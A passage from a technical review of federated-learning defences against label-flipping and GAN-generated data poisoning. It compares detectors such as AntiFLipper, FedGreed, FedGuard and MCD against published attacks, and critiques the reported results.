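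Rahman and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 100 clients and on CIFAR-10 with 20. In every test, 40% of the clients swapped digits or classes in fixed pairs. Under a constant attack, the server removed all the malicious clients and no honest ones, finishing by round 11 on MNIST and round 18 on CIFAR-10.

The table gives their non-IID results. Like most researchers in this field, they simulated uneven data with a Dirichlet distribution, which splits each class randomly among the clients. Its parameter $\alpha$ sets how even the split is. They used $\alpha=1$, which makes the data mildly uneven, whereas at 0.1 many clients hold only a few classes. The accuracies are averages over all rounds, and the times cover only the server's aggregation step.

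| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST time | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 54.0% | 4.4 ms | 51.0% | 50 ms |
| Median | 95.7% | 13.1 ms | 60.9% | 712 ms |
| Multi-Krum | 96.7% | 13.7 ms | 44.1% | 727 ms |
| LFighter | 96.8% | 119.4 ms | 64.6% | 449 ms |
| AntiFLipper | 96.8% | 3.0 ms | 68.2% | 48 ms |

AntiFLipper is slightly faster than plain averaging, partly because the server has fewer models to average once it has removed the attackers. The clients do the extra work of checking accuracy, which Rahman and colleagues estimate adds about 11% to each client's computing, or about 1% if the client checks only a tenth of its data.

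AntiFLipper's 3.7-point lead over LFighter on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that it is more accurate. When the clients checked only a tenth of their data, its accuracy on evenly divided CIFAR-10 rose from 70.1% to 74.8%, even though a smaller sample should make the check less reliable. Similar runs may therefore differ by nearly five points, which is more than the lead.

The method also depends on the attacker being weak. Rahman and colleagues assume that a malicious client can change its labels but can't alter the training program, the update or the reported accuracy, perhaps because secure hardware protects them. A client that could lie about its accuracy would report a figure near the average and stay trusted. So AntiFLipper is a defence against bad labels, and Rahman and colleagues don't claim that it stops Byzantine clients in general.

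### Scoring models on trusted data

If the server has some labelled data of its own, it can run the test itself. Kritharakis and colleagues had the server average only the models with a low loss on trusted data. They tested this with ten clients, five of them malicious, and evenly divided data. Under label flipping, accuracy was 64.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.4% on MNIST, within about two points of the results without an attack, while FedAvg fell to 31.8% and 36.7%.

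Multi-Krum did just as well on CIFAR-10, at 65.1%, but managed only 49.8% on MNIST. The flipped labels on MNIST made the malicious updates more similar to one another than the honest updates were, so Multi-Krum, which favours similar updates, often chose the malicious ones. Testing on trusted data avoids this mistake because malicious models still have a high loss when they are similar to one another.

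*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to non-IID data. The server ranks the clients' models by their loss on the trusted data. It starts with the best one and keeps averaging in the next best as long as the loss of the average falls.

Suppose a model has a single parameter $x$ and the loss on trusted data is $(x-1)^2$. Four clients send 0.8, 1.3, 1.5 and −1, with losses of 0.04, 0.09, 0.25 and 4. Averaging the two values with the lowest losses gives 1.05 and a loss of 0.0025, which is lower than the 0.04 from 0.8 alone. Adding 1.5 would give 1.2 and raise the loss back to 0.04, so the server stops at two. This excludes the outlier, −1, without needing a count of the attackers, but it also excludes 1.5, which may well have come from an honest client.

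This rule is appealing because the chosen model always does at least as well on the trusted data as the best honest client's model, even if only one client is honest. An attacker's model can rank first only if it does at least as well on that data as every honest model, so it can't be doing much visible damage.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under label flipping, averaged over the rounds after the attack began. Without an attack, both methods reached roughly 65% with mildly uneven data ($\alpha=1$) and 50% with very uneven data ($\alpha=0.1$).

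| Malicious clients out of ten | FedAvg, mild | FedGreed, mild | FedAvg, strong | FedGreed, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.8% | 63.2% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| 5 | 30.9% | 61.6% | 25.8% | 37.6% |
| 8 | 9.4% | 52.5% | 13.3% | 17.4% |

When eight of ten clients are malicious, the median and the trimmed mean fail, but FedGreed still works tolerably if the data is only mildly uneven across clients. It doesn't if the data is very uneven, and better detection might not have helped much. The two honest clients may hold only a few of the ten classes between them, and removing the malicious updates doesn't supply images of the missing classes.

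FedGreed handled random noise even worse. When data was spread very unevenly across clients and three malicious clients added noise to their updates, its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 19.4%, compared with 79.8% for Multi-Krum. A model trained on only one or two classes does so badly on a balanced trusted set that a noisy model can score just as well. A detector that copes with flipped labels can therefore fail against a cruder attack, which weakens the claim that a defender needn't predict the type of attack.

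The server in these experiments also had plenty of trusted data. For CIFAR-10, it scored the models on 5,000 images, as many as the average client had for training. Kritharakis and colleagues suggest that one trusted participant could act as the server, which might suit a group of hospitals. This seems less workable for a company that chose federated learning because it can't collect its users' data.

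### Testing clients on images they were told to learn

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) needs far less trusted data because every client trains on it. It borrows from membership inference, a technique for guessing whether an example was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. If a client's model still has low confidence on the server's trusted images after training on them, something has probably gone wrong.

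Before the federation starts, the server copies a handful of clean images many times and trains 100 practice models on them, some honestly and others corrupted with known attacks, including label flipping. One honest model serves as the reference. The server compares each practice model's predictions on the clean images with the reference's, computing the mean squared difference in probabilities and the average difference in the probability of the correct class. If the reference gives the correct class probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93 on two images and another model gives it 0.60 and 0.50, the average difference is 0.39. The server then trains a support vector machine to separate honest from malicious models using these two measures.

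During real training, each client adds the same copied images to its own data. The server computes the two numbers for every returned model and averages only the models that pass. If none passes, it uses the model with the smallest squared difference from the reference.

Jiang and colleagues tested FedGuard with up to 27 of 30 clients malicious, under seven simultaneous attacks and an extremely uneven data split ($\alpha=0.01$). With 27 malicious clients, FedGuard reached 92.9% accuracy on MNIST, 84.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 87.3% on a traffic-sign dataset, compared with 97.3%, 85.9% and 99.2% for FedAvg without any attack. In a separate MNIST test with one honest client and seven attackers, each using a different method, FedGuard never accepted a malicious client in ten rounds, while FLTrust accepted the label flipper in nine of those rounds.

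These figures are hard to reconcile with the set-up. At $\alpha=0.01$, nearly all the images of any one digit go to one or two clients. Three honest clients out of 30 would normally hold only a few of the ten digits, and a model can't learn digits missing from its data, even if every bad update is filtered out. Yet accuracy was 92.9% with three honest clients and 84.8% with only one. Perhaps the honest clients happened to hold most of the digits, or the split was milder than its parameter suggests. Either way, the results don't show that a federation can usually train an accurate model on such uneven data when only 10% of its clients are honest.

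FedGuard also combines detection with simulated poison, by training its detector on attacks that the server already knows. Each client receives the clean set, which is about 0.01% of the data, or roughly seven MNIST images. A malicious client that knows the method could evade it by training correctly on those images and flipping the labels on everything else. Jiang and colleagues did not test this attack.

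### When an honest client looks like an attacker

An honest client with rare data can produce an unusual gradient, a low accuracy or a high loss, so the newer detectors share the weakness that Multi-Krum showed in Park and colleagues' tests.

Under AntiFLipper's trust formula, a server can expel an honest client with unusual data long before it expels attackers. Suppose a federation has 100 clients, and one is a hospital with unusual patients, on whose data the shared model is 20 points less accurate than average. The hospital loses $0.1\times0.2^2=0.004$ of trust each round, so its starting trust of 0.01 is gone after three rounds. Now suppose 40 clients relabel only their 7s, and the shared model classifies every digit correctly 90% of the time. The model's accuracy on these clients' data is about 5 points below average, so they lose only about 0.0003 of trust each round and take more than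 30 rounds to fall below the threshold.

Rahman and colleagues accept that persistently low accuracy doesn't reveal its cause. They reply that AntiFLipper removes a client only after six rounds of low accuracy, which protects a client that has a bad round or two but not the hospital, whose data are unusual in every round. Their perfect detection record comes from mildly uneven data, and they say it shouldn't be extended to stronger skew.

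Removing the wrong clients can be worse than doing nothing. In the same experiments, a detector called FoolsGold averaged 0.36% accuracy on evenly divided MNIST, while FedAvg, with no defence, reached 51.9%. Guessing would give 10%, but the model trained with FoolsGold had learned the attackers' swapped labels almost perfectly. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates look alike, on the assumption that they are fake accounts run by one attacker. When data is evenly divided, honest clients' updates look alike too, so FoolsGold probably suppressed them.

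A better reply is a detector that tries to keep unusual honest clients. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server knows that a few clients are honest. The server reduces all the updates to the two dimensions in which they differ most, then groups updates that lie close together. The distances between the known honest clients' updates set the limit for what counts as close, so the limit adapts from round to round.

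Some honest updates will still lie outside the group, so a small neural network generates artificial points around the group's edge. An honest update near one of these points can join the group through it. The server deletes the artificial points before averaging. On a news recommendation task, however, using them improved the results by only about 0.1 points, so they seem to have recovered few useful updates. Zhang and colleagues also don't state how unevenly they divided their image data, so it is hard to say whether EnCAgg would treat the unusual hospital any better.

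### Thresholds and the number of attackers

Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean need an estimate of how many clients are malicious. They let in malicious updates if the estimate is too low and discard honest ones if it is too high. The number may also change from round to round, since a malicious client can behave well for a while to earn trust.

None of the newer detectors described here needs the number of attackers as an input. Kritharakis and colleagues use the gap between low and high losses as the cutoff, FedGreed stops adding updates when the average stops improving, and EnCAgg measures distances between known honest clients. AntiFLipper's counter never resets, so a client can't erase its record by behaving well for a few rounds. When Rahman and colleagues had attackers start halfway through training, or attack only once every 15 rounds, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 70.6% and 72.7%.

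Detection still involves guesswork. Splitting the losses into two groups always produces a high-loss group, even when every client is honest. With evenly divided data this barely reduced accuracy (67.0% on CIFAR-10 without an attack, against 67.3% for FedAvg), but with uneven data the high-loss group could be the clients with rare classes. AntiFLipper's cut-off of 0.0005 works with 20 or 100 clients, but with more than 2,000 the starting trust of $1/N$ is already below it, so the server would begin counting violations against everyone. An operator would have to rescale the cut-off and check that the new value still worked.

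### Attacks that look ordinary

A label flipper who knows about the detector can flip fewer labels. Flipping a tenth of them leaves a much fainter trace in the last layer and lowers the client's reported accuracy only slightly, but it also pushes the model much less in the wrong direction. The best answer supporters of detection have is that an attacker who can only change labels must do less damage to stay hidden. Rahman and colleagues make the same point but give no upper bound on the damage a hidden attacker could still do, and several such clients could coordinate.

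Attackers who alter their updates directly have more freedom. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) studied malicious clients that don't communicate with one another, see anyone else's updates or know which defence the server uses. Even so, with 20% of clients malicious, most of the defences tested, including several that filter or cluster updates, failed to prevent serious losses of accuracy. Like LIE, the attack keeps malicious updates within the ordinary variation among honest ones.

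FLTrust was the most robust method in Mouri and colleagues' tests because it uses a trusted dataset, but it became much less accurate when the classes in that dataset were imbalanced. Where no trusted data exist, they recommend Multi-Krum, but only if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

EnCAgg gives some reason for optimism. With 60% of clients malicious, it kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 80% against three attacks that disguise altered updates, while most rival defences fell below 20%. Zhang and colleagues also tested it against an attacker who knew the aggregation rule and could see the honest updates. EnCAgg's accuracy fell from 97.5% with 10% of clients malicious to 94.7% with 60%, while every rival ended below 77%. Detectors should face this kind of test, but EnCAgg's inventors designed the attack, so an outside group's attempt would be better evidence.

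Neither study tested flipped labels. Both examined a stronger attacker, and their evidence suggests that reliable detection needs something the attacker can't imitate or influence, such as trusted data or clients known to be honest.

### Whether plain label flipping needs a defence at all

Some researchers doubt that either kind of defence is worth using against ordinary label flipping. Peng, Li and Ling (2024) argue in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust Than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* that plain averaging can beat robust aggregation rules when clients can only corrupt labels and honest clients' data differ enough from one another.

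A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose two of ten clients flip labels, and their average update is a distance $A$ from the honest average. A plain average then misses the honest average by $0.2A$, a squared error of $0.04A^2$. Under Bareilles and colleagues' lower limit, no rule can guarantee this federation a squared error below a third of the spread among honest updates. Plain averaging therefore does better than the best possible guarantee whenever $A$ is less than about 2.9 times the typical distance of an honest update from the honest average. Clients that flip labels still train in the ordinary way, so $A$ can't grow without limit, and when honest updates differ widely, a label flipper's update may not be much further from the honest average than they are.

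The argument fails if an attacker can send any update, because $A$ then has no limit. It also compares averaging with a robust rule's worst-case guarantee, but the rule may do much better than that against an attack as simple as label flipping. Finally, the argument does not rule out detectors that use trusted data, which the median and Krum do not use.

The FedGreed experiments also include the older rules, so they allow a partial check of Peng, Li and Ling's condition. With three of ten clients flipping labels on very uneven CIFAR-10 data, FedAvg reached 34.8%, the trimmed mean 34.5% and the median 32.5%. With mildly uneven data the order reversed, and FedAvg was lowest at 53.8%. Both results fit the condition. But on very uneven Fashion-MNIST data, FedAvg reached only 63.6% and the trimmed mean 75.5%, so uneven data alone don't guarantee that averaging does better. On the very uneven CIFAR-10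 data, FedGreed beat FedAvg by almost nine points.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that untargeted poisoning does little harm to real production systems, even when the server uses only simple defences that need little computation. Their argument depends on scale, because an attacker would have to compromise 200,000 devices to control 20% of a federation of a million phones. If the attacker controls 0.1% instead, the shift in the average is 200 times smaller. By the quadratic estimate used earlier for FedDefender, the increase in loss late in training would be 40,000 times smaller.

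Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion, which they take to be that FedAvg alone is enough. They argue that malware could infect many phones without the attacker coordinating them. This makes a 20% share easier to imagine, but they don't show that anyone has achieved one. They disagree mostly about altered updates, since they too think poisoned data has little effect on overall accuracy.

The reassurance doesn't extend to small federations. In a federation of ten hospitals, one hospital with a faulty labelling system makes up 10% of the clients, even without an attacker. In Yin and colleagues' tests, that share did serious damage to a plain average.

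## Whether either defence stops poison made with GANs

A client that flips labels can only mislabel images it already has, but a GAN can give it new images that no honest client or server has.

### What a generator gives an attacker

In a GAN, the generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. They train on

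$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

where $x$ is a real image. If the discriminator gives real images a probability of 0.9 and fakes 0.1, the expression equals about −0.21. If the generator improves until the discriminator gives everything 0.5, it falls to −1.39. In a conditional GAN both networks also receive a class label, so the user can ask the generator for an image of a particular class.

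An attacker can use a generator to imitate data that other clients hold, or to enlarge a small dataset of its own. *Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack of the first kind. The attacker poses as an honest participant while training a GAN to imitate typical examples from the other clients. It then computes a poisoned update from the generated images and scales it up before sending it. The shared model reached more than 80% accuracy on both the attacker's task and its intended task.

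PoisonGAN, a 2020 attack by some of the same researchers, uses the shared model as the discriminator. The shared model has learned from every client, so it can guide the generator towards data that the attacker has never seen. But the shared model has to learn something about those data first, so the attacker may have to wait many rounds. The delay also gives the server earlier, honest updates from that client to compare with its later ones.

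### An attack that starts in the first round

The attacker in *GAN-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks and Their Mitigation in Federated Learning Systems* (Psychogyios, Velivassaki and colleagues, 2023) does not have to wait, because it trains its GAN before the federation starts. It controls 30% of the clients and trains the GAN on their pooled images. The malicious clients keep their own correctly labelled data and add the generated images, so their updates should stay fairly close to honest ones. The attacker cannot alter the training program or edit the updates directly.

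The shared model was trained to recognise diseases from photographs of grapevine leaves. The dataset has 4,639 images in four classes: healthy leaves, black rot, leaf blight and Esca (also called black measles). Every client had a similar number of images and a similar mixture of classes, so the experiment did not test non-IID data. Training lasted 50 rounds.

In one attack, the malicious clients gave random labels to generated images of all four classes, so about a quarter of the labels would be right by chance. Under plain averaging, accuracy fell by up to 25 points according to the paper's abstract, and by 25 to 30 according to its main text. Krum recovered about 7 points and the median about 5. The trimmed mean also recovered about 5, even though the server knew the number of malicious clients when it set the trimmed mean.

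In the other, targeted attack, the malicious clients generated only images of leaf blight and labelled them "healthy". The final model classified 56% of real leaf-blight images as healthy (58% in the main text), compared with 2.5% without an attack. It did about as well on the other classes as it did without the attack. With any of the three robust rules, the model still classified about 51% of leaf-blight images as healthy.

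Psychogyios and colleagues attribute this failure to the rules working on one parameter at a time, which lets many poisoned values through. That may be true of the median and the trimmed mean, but Krum selects a whole update. Krum more likely failed because the malicious clients trained on images from the same generator, which made their updates similar to one another. Kritharakis and colleagues saw Multi-Krum select malicious updates for this reason on MNIST.

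The experiments also leave out ordinary label flipping, in which the same clients would mislabel real leaf photographs, so it is impossible to tell how much of the damage comes from the GAN and how much from the wrong labels. The generated images were not especially good. Their Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, fell from nearly 500 to about 160 during training, but good generators on standard datasets score far lower. The wrong labels may therefore matter more than how convincing the images are.

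### Repairing the model with clean data

The defence that Psychogyios and colleagues propose trains the shared model further on correctly labelled images, rather than looking for malicious clients. The server holds a set of these images half the size of one client's dataset, and trains the model on it for five more rounds after the clients finish training.

The repair trains the model on the server's clean, correctly labelled images, not on simulated poison. The server therefore doesn't have to predict the attack, but it does need data that cover whatever the attack damaged. After the repair, the model no longer classified leaf blight as healthy, and its results on the other classes barely changed. Under the random-label attack, the repair raised accuracy from 50% to 62%.

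Psychogyios and colleagues say the repaired model's 62% accuracy equals that of a model that was never attacked, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If the attack lowered accuracy by 25 points to 50%, the unattacked model should have scored about 75%, and the repair recovered only about half the loss. If the repair was complete, the attack lowered accuracy by only 12 points. The 25-point drop may come from a particular round rather than the end of training, but it would still be inconsistent with the reported recovery.

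They also report no control in which the server gives an unattacked model the same five extra rounds. The grapevine model was not very accurate, and more training on clean images might have improved it anyway. This matters less for the targeted attack, since general improvement is unlikely to remove such a specific error.

Clean training should work best on errors that show up on clean images. If the server has correctly labelled pictures of leaf blight and the model classifies them as healthy, the loss is high, and ordinary training moves the model back towards the correct label. A backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger doesn't raise the loss on clean images. The analysis behind FL-WBC suggests that such a backdoor could survive clean training, because honest training barely affects parameter changes in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Psychogyios and colleagues describe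 their method as a defence against backdoors, but neither of their attacks uses a trigger.

The method also needs labelled data at the server, which many federations set out to avoid. If the server's images came from one vineyard, five rounds of training on them could pull the model towards that vineyard's conditions. Psychogyios and colleagues list a defence that needs no server data as future work.

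### Blurred images that keep their labels

Later attacks were designed to be harder to notice. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) introduced VagueGAN in *A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure*. It generates deliberately vague, noisy versions of a malicious client's own images, and the client replaces all its data with these versions. The attack doesn't rely on changing labels, so a detector that looks for flipped labels may miss it.

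Sun and colleagues claim that VagueGAN evades filters that compress each client's model to a point in two dimensions so that the server can look for outliers. The compression can be done with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which a set of models differs most, or with another method called UMAP. In their plots, models poisoned by label flipping form a separate cluster, while those poisoned with VagueGAN lie close to the honest models.

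But VagueGAN did little damage. The federation had 60 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The table shows the shared model's accuracy when 30% of clients were malicious. In the label-flipping attack, the malicious clients relabelled a single class.

| Dataset and split | No attack | Label flipping | Label flipping with PoisonGAN images | VagueGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, even | 87.97% | 85.48% | 85.09% | 84.77% |
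| CIFAR-10, even | 76.28% | 72.85% | 72.66% | 71.93% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 73.61% | 68.78% | 68.66% | 67.79% |

The largest loss from VagueGAN was 5.8 points, and on MNIST it never exceeded 1.3. Some of that loss may come from missing data, because almost a third of the clients had stopped contributing useful images. A server that identified and removed all of those clients would have lost the same images.

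Sun and colleagues acknowledge that noisier images do more damage but also move the poisoned models further from the honest ones. This supports the argument that an attacker who controls only the data must do less harm to stay hidden.

The table also shows how much a GAN adds to label flipping, which is rarely measured. Enlarging the malicious datasets with PoisonGAN's images lowered accuracy by less than half a point in every setting tested. The generated images made up only 10% of each malicious dataset, so a larger share might lower accuracy further.

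### Catching a client that is too consistent

Sun and colleagues propose Model Consistency-Based Defense (MCD). A GAN's outputs tend to resemble one another, and a malicious client trains on the same outputs every round, so its successive models are closer together than an honest client's.

The server compresses each client's models to two dimensions and stores them for 80 rounds. For client $i$ it computes the centre of these points, $c_i$, and their average distance from that centre, $d_i$. It also needs reference values, $c_0$ and $d_0$, from at least one client known to be honest and others that behave like it. The server can play the part of the honest client itself. Each client then gets the score

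$$h_i=\lambda_1\frac{\lVert c_i-c_0\rVert}{d_0}+\lambda_2\,|d_0-d_i|$$

with $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=2$ in the tests. The first term is large for a client whose models lie in an unusual place, as they do under label flipping. The second is large for a client whose models are unusually scattered or unusually close together, as under VagueGAN. The server removes any client whose score exceeds the median score by a chosen factor between 1 and 3.

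In a label-flipping test with 20 clients, the four malicious clients scored between 8.2 and 9.1, and the honest ones between 0.7 and 4.2. The median over all clients was about 2.3. A cut-off of three times the median, or 6.8, separates the two groups. At 1.5 times the median, the cut-off would be 3.4, and the server would expel an honest client even though the data were evenly divided.

Sun and colleagues report that MCD identifies GAN-poisoned models better than the filters based on PCA or UMAP. But they expect it to work only if the attacker keeps using the same generator, and say a more varied attack might go undetected. MCD treats a client's consistency as suspicious, while AdaAggRL, the server policy trained by reinforcement learning, counts it in the client's favour. A server running both checks would need to know how much consistency is normal, which depends on how much data a client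 has and how varied the data are.

### Generated images with another class's label

In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) again used wrong labels. Their generator makes images that look like one class but carry the label of another, so the shared model learns to confuse the two. They tested the attack on photographs of steel defects, power-line equipment and material textures, with 20 clients, 40% of them malicious. Ten clients took part in each round.

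Without a defence, the attack succeeded 84.0% of the time on average. The abstract gives this number as the attack's lead over rival methods, but the lead in the results was between 15.6 and 30.8 percentage points. Liu and colleagues then tried three server defences, each on a different dataset. RLR adjusts the learning rate when the direction or size of updates looks anomalous. FLAME clusters the updates and adds noise to limit the effect of any malicious ones that get through.

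| Defence and dataset | Success of ordinary label flipping | Success of PoiCGAN |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, power-line equipment | 8.7% | 56.5% |
| RLR, steel defects | 25.0% | 70.0% |
| Krum, textures | 15.0% | 75.0% |

These differences are much larger than any in the VagueGAN experiments, and they are the best evidence that generated images can get past filters that stop ordinary label flipping. But the FLAME result seems to come from very few images. Its percentages match 2 and 13 out of 23, and one of the power-line classes has exactly 23 test images. A success rate of 56.5% on 23 images has a standard error of about 10 points, so the exact rate is uncertain, although the gap is too wide to be luck.

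The share of malicious clients was also very high. Krum's original guarantee requires more than $2f+2$ participants to tolerate $f$ malicious ones, so it does not apply with four malicious clients among ten participants. Because each defence was tested on only one dataset, the table isn't enough to tell whether FLAME resists the attack better than Krum.

The attack was also sometimes noticeable. On steel defects with RLR, the shared model's accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 94.4% for a model trained without an attack or a defence. RLR may have caused some of that gap, since accuracy under the three rival attacks was between 82% and 88%. An operator who knew what accuracy to expect would still have noticed a problem.

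Liu and colleagues measure stealth much as the VagueGAN researchers do, by the distance between honest and malicious models after compression to two dimensions. Two models that are close together in such a plot may still be easy to distinguish by other means. For example, a generated picture with a wrong label should affect the last layer, which LFighter analyses, in much the same way as a real picture with a wrong label.

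In the grapevine attack, however, the malicious clients also hold correctly labelled pictures, which partly cancel this trace. Suppose a client has equal numbers of real leaf-blight pictures labelled correctly and generated ones labelled "healthy", and the network represents both kinds alike. When the model gives "leaf blight" a probability of 0.5, each correct picture contributes $-0.5h$ to the gradient for that class and each wrong one $+0.5h$, so the trace vanishes. When the probability is 0.9, the contributions are $-0.1h$ and $+0.9h$, and the trace is clear. A last-layer detector might therefore miss the attack early in training and catch it later. No published test of LFighter against any of these attacks has shown whether this happens.

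These attacks were also not tested against a server that scores every client's model on trusted data. The filters they evaded mostly compare updates with one another. A model that classifies half of all leaf-blight images as healthy would have an obviously high loss on trusted pictures of leaf blight, no matter how realistic its training images were. VagueGAN's models would be harder to catch this way because they are only slightly worse than honest clients' models.

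### A generator that makes test images for the server

A server without trusted data might generate its own. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025) test clients' models on images produced by a generator. They credit an earlier team with the idea of checking updates with a GAN, but that team's method needed outside data.

Their generator receives random numbers $z$ and a class label $y$. In place of a discriminator, the server uses the current shared model $F_w$ and keeps it fixed while the generator trains on

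$$\min_G\ \mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_w(G(z,y)),\,y\big)\big]$$

The generator thus learns to make images that the shared model assigns to the requested class. It is trained without real images, and its outputs need not be recognizable to people. Only the generator learns, so the two networks don't compete as they would in a standard GAN.

Each round proceeds as follows.

1. The server sends out the shared model, and the selected clients train it on their own data.
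2. Meanwhile, the server trains the generator against the same shared model and produces an equal number of images for each class.
3. When the clients return their models, the server measures each one's accuracy or loss on these images.
4. It rejects the models that score badly and aggregates the rest.

Zafar and colleagues tried three ways to decide which scores are bad: a fixed threshold, the average score in that round, and a split into two clusters, where the server keeps the cluster containing the best model. None of these methods requires knowing how many attackers there are.

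Using the average score as the cutoff works well when there are attackers. If seven honest models score between 90% and 96% and three malicious ones score 5%, the average is about 67% and every honest model passes. But if all ten clients are honest and score between 87% and 96%, the average is 91.5% and the server rejects half of them. In the experiments on CIFAR-10 data split nearly evenly, the filter accepted 96% of honest updates when 30% of clients were malicious, but only 60% when none were. Accuracy without attackers was still 88%, the same as FedAvg's, probably because clients with similar data can replace one another.

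### Results and failures of the synthetic test

Zafar and colleagues used 100 clients and ran 200 rounds, with ten clients in each round. The table gives accuracy under label flipping, with 30% of clients malicious and the average score as the threshold. The geometric median is a robust rule that picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Data split and dataset | FedAvg | Geometric median | Synthetic test |
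|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even, MNIST | 11% | 11% | 99% |
| Nearly even, Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 10% | 89% |
| Nearly even, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 86% | 87% |
| Very uneven, MNIST | 10% | 98% | 11% |
| Very uneven, Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Very uneven, CIFAR-10 | 33% | 42% | 62% |

When data was spread almost evenly across clients, the synthetic test kept almost all of the attack-free accuracy, and it did equally well against random noise, reversed updates and inner product manipulation. Its advantage comes partly from scoring each model separately. If a server draws ten clients at random from a pool in which 30 of 100 are malicious, malicious clients will be the majority in about eight of 200 rounds on average. The geometric median can fail in those rounds, but the synthetic test can still reject each bad model.

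The label-flipping clients also multiplied their updates by four, which made the attack more damaging and may have made the malicious models easier to recognise. The results therefore don't show how well the filter would detect label-flipping updates of normal size.

With very uneven data ($\alpha=0.1$ in the Dirichlet split), the method sometimes failed completely. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 10% even without attackers, compared with 85% for plain FedAvg, and the filter rejected 64% of honest updates. On MNIST, accuracy held up with 20% label flippers but collapsed at 30%. Zafar and colleagues' claim that their adaptive filters preserve high accuracy under both extreme unevenness and 30% malicious clients holds for most of their CIFAR-10 results but not for these.

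The likely cause is that honest clients with rare data score badly on test images spread evenly over ten classes. Once the server rejects these clients, the next shared model will be worse at the classes that only they hold.

The test's images also can't replace a trusted dataset, because they come from a model that the clients trained. If poison changes what the shared model classifies as leaf blight, the next generator will produce images to match, and honest clients will begin to do worse on the test. Although the attackers in these experiments were active throughout training, the filter worked on nearly even data, so this problem doesn't defeat it when honest clients dominate the early rounds.

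On CIFAR-10, a fixed threshold rejected about 97% of honest updates and limited accuracy to 56% without an attack, even though the data were spread almost evenly across clients. The same kind of threshold worked well on MNIST, so an operator would have to find a suitable value for each task.

Zafar and colleagues left targeted attacks, backdoors and adaptive attackers to future work, and none of their attacks used a GAN. Their filter would probably detect the grapevine attack at full strength, since a model that misclassifies one of four classes loses up to 25 percentage points of accuracy on balanced test images. With 100 classes, the same error would lower accuracy by at most one point, which could look like ordinary variation.

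### What the label-flipping results imply

No study covered here has tested whether training on simulated poison stops GAN poisoning. None of the attack papers, from Zhang and colleagues to Liu and colleagues, reports such a test. The main trials of FedDefender, in which honest clients practise on wrong labels, used flipped labels and altered updates. Any answer therefore has to be inferred from how closely GAN poison resembles those attacks.

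The random-label attack on grapevine leaves comes closest to ordinary label flipping. Its images resemble real ones, its labels are mostly wrong, and the harm appears in the honest clients' own loss, where flatter parameters should help. PoisonGAN's images had only a small effect in the VagueGAN experiments, which also suggests that using a generator can leave a label-flipping attack largely unchanged. Liu and colleagues observe that when their generator trains for too long, its images become so realistic that the attack turns into ordinary label flipping. If FedDefender helps against flipped labels on real photographs, it probably also helps at least somewhat against random labels on close imitations.

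The inference is weaker for targeted attacks. FedDefender's clients take labels from similar images, so their simulated errors are spread over many classes, while the grapevine attacker steadily pushes the model to classify leaf blight as healthy. Honest clients with leaf-blight images will at least correct this error in every round. If only one client has such images, there is much less correction, and that client's simulated poison may not include leaf blight labelled as healthy.

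The label-flipping results don't cover VagueGAN, because it damages the images and need not change the labels. The clean-label experiments of Geiping and colleagues don't cover it either, because a generated image may differ from every real image by more than their perturbation bound. FLIP failed with random triggers, so it isn't safe to assume that training on arbitrary simulated poison will work.

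An experiment could settle much of this. Malicious clients would train on real images with wrong labels in one federation, and on generated images with the same wrong labels in another. Honest clients would train with and without simulated poison in both. In a third federation, honest clients would add correctly labelled images instead, to show whether the defence resists poison or only improves training in general. Honest clients could also create the simulated poison by mislabelling images from their own generator, though a client with little data would struggle to train one.

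## Whether training on adversarial examples also protects against poisoning

Most papers on "federated adversarial training" are about evasion, in which an attacker alters inputs to fool the finished model. Clients train on these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, and don't simulate poisoning. The training still protects models against some kinds of poisoning, so it is easy to mistake it for a general defence.

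### How clients train on adversarial examples

In a federation, the min-max problem of evasion adversarial training becomes

$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;w)\Big]$$

where $D_k$ is client $k$'s data and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change.

Clients usually approximate the worst change by projected gradient descent:

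$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x^t,y;w))\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and $\Pi$ limits each pixel's total change to $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.01$, a pixel that starts at a brightness of 0.5 can reach 0.8 after 30 steps, and more steps can't raise it above that.

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, gave one of the first accounts of this training in a federation. A client takes a batch of $N$ images, alters $K$ of them, and computes

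$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x_i^{\text{adv}},y_i;w)+\sum_{i=K+1}^{N}\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i;w)$$

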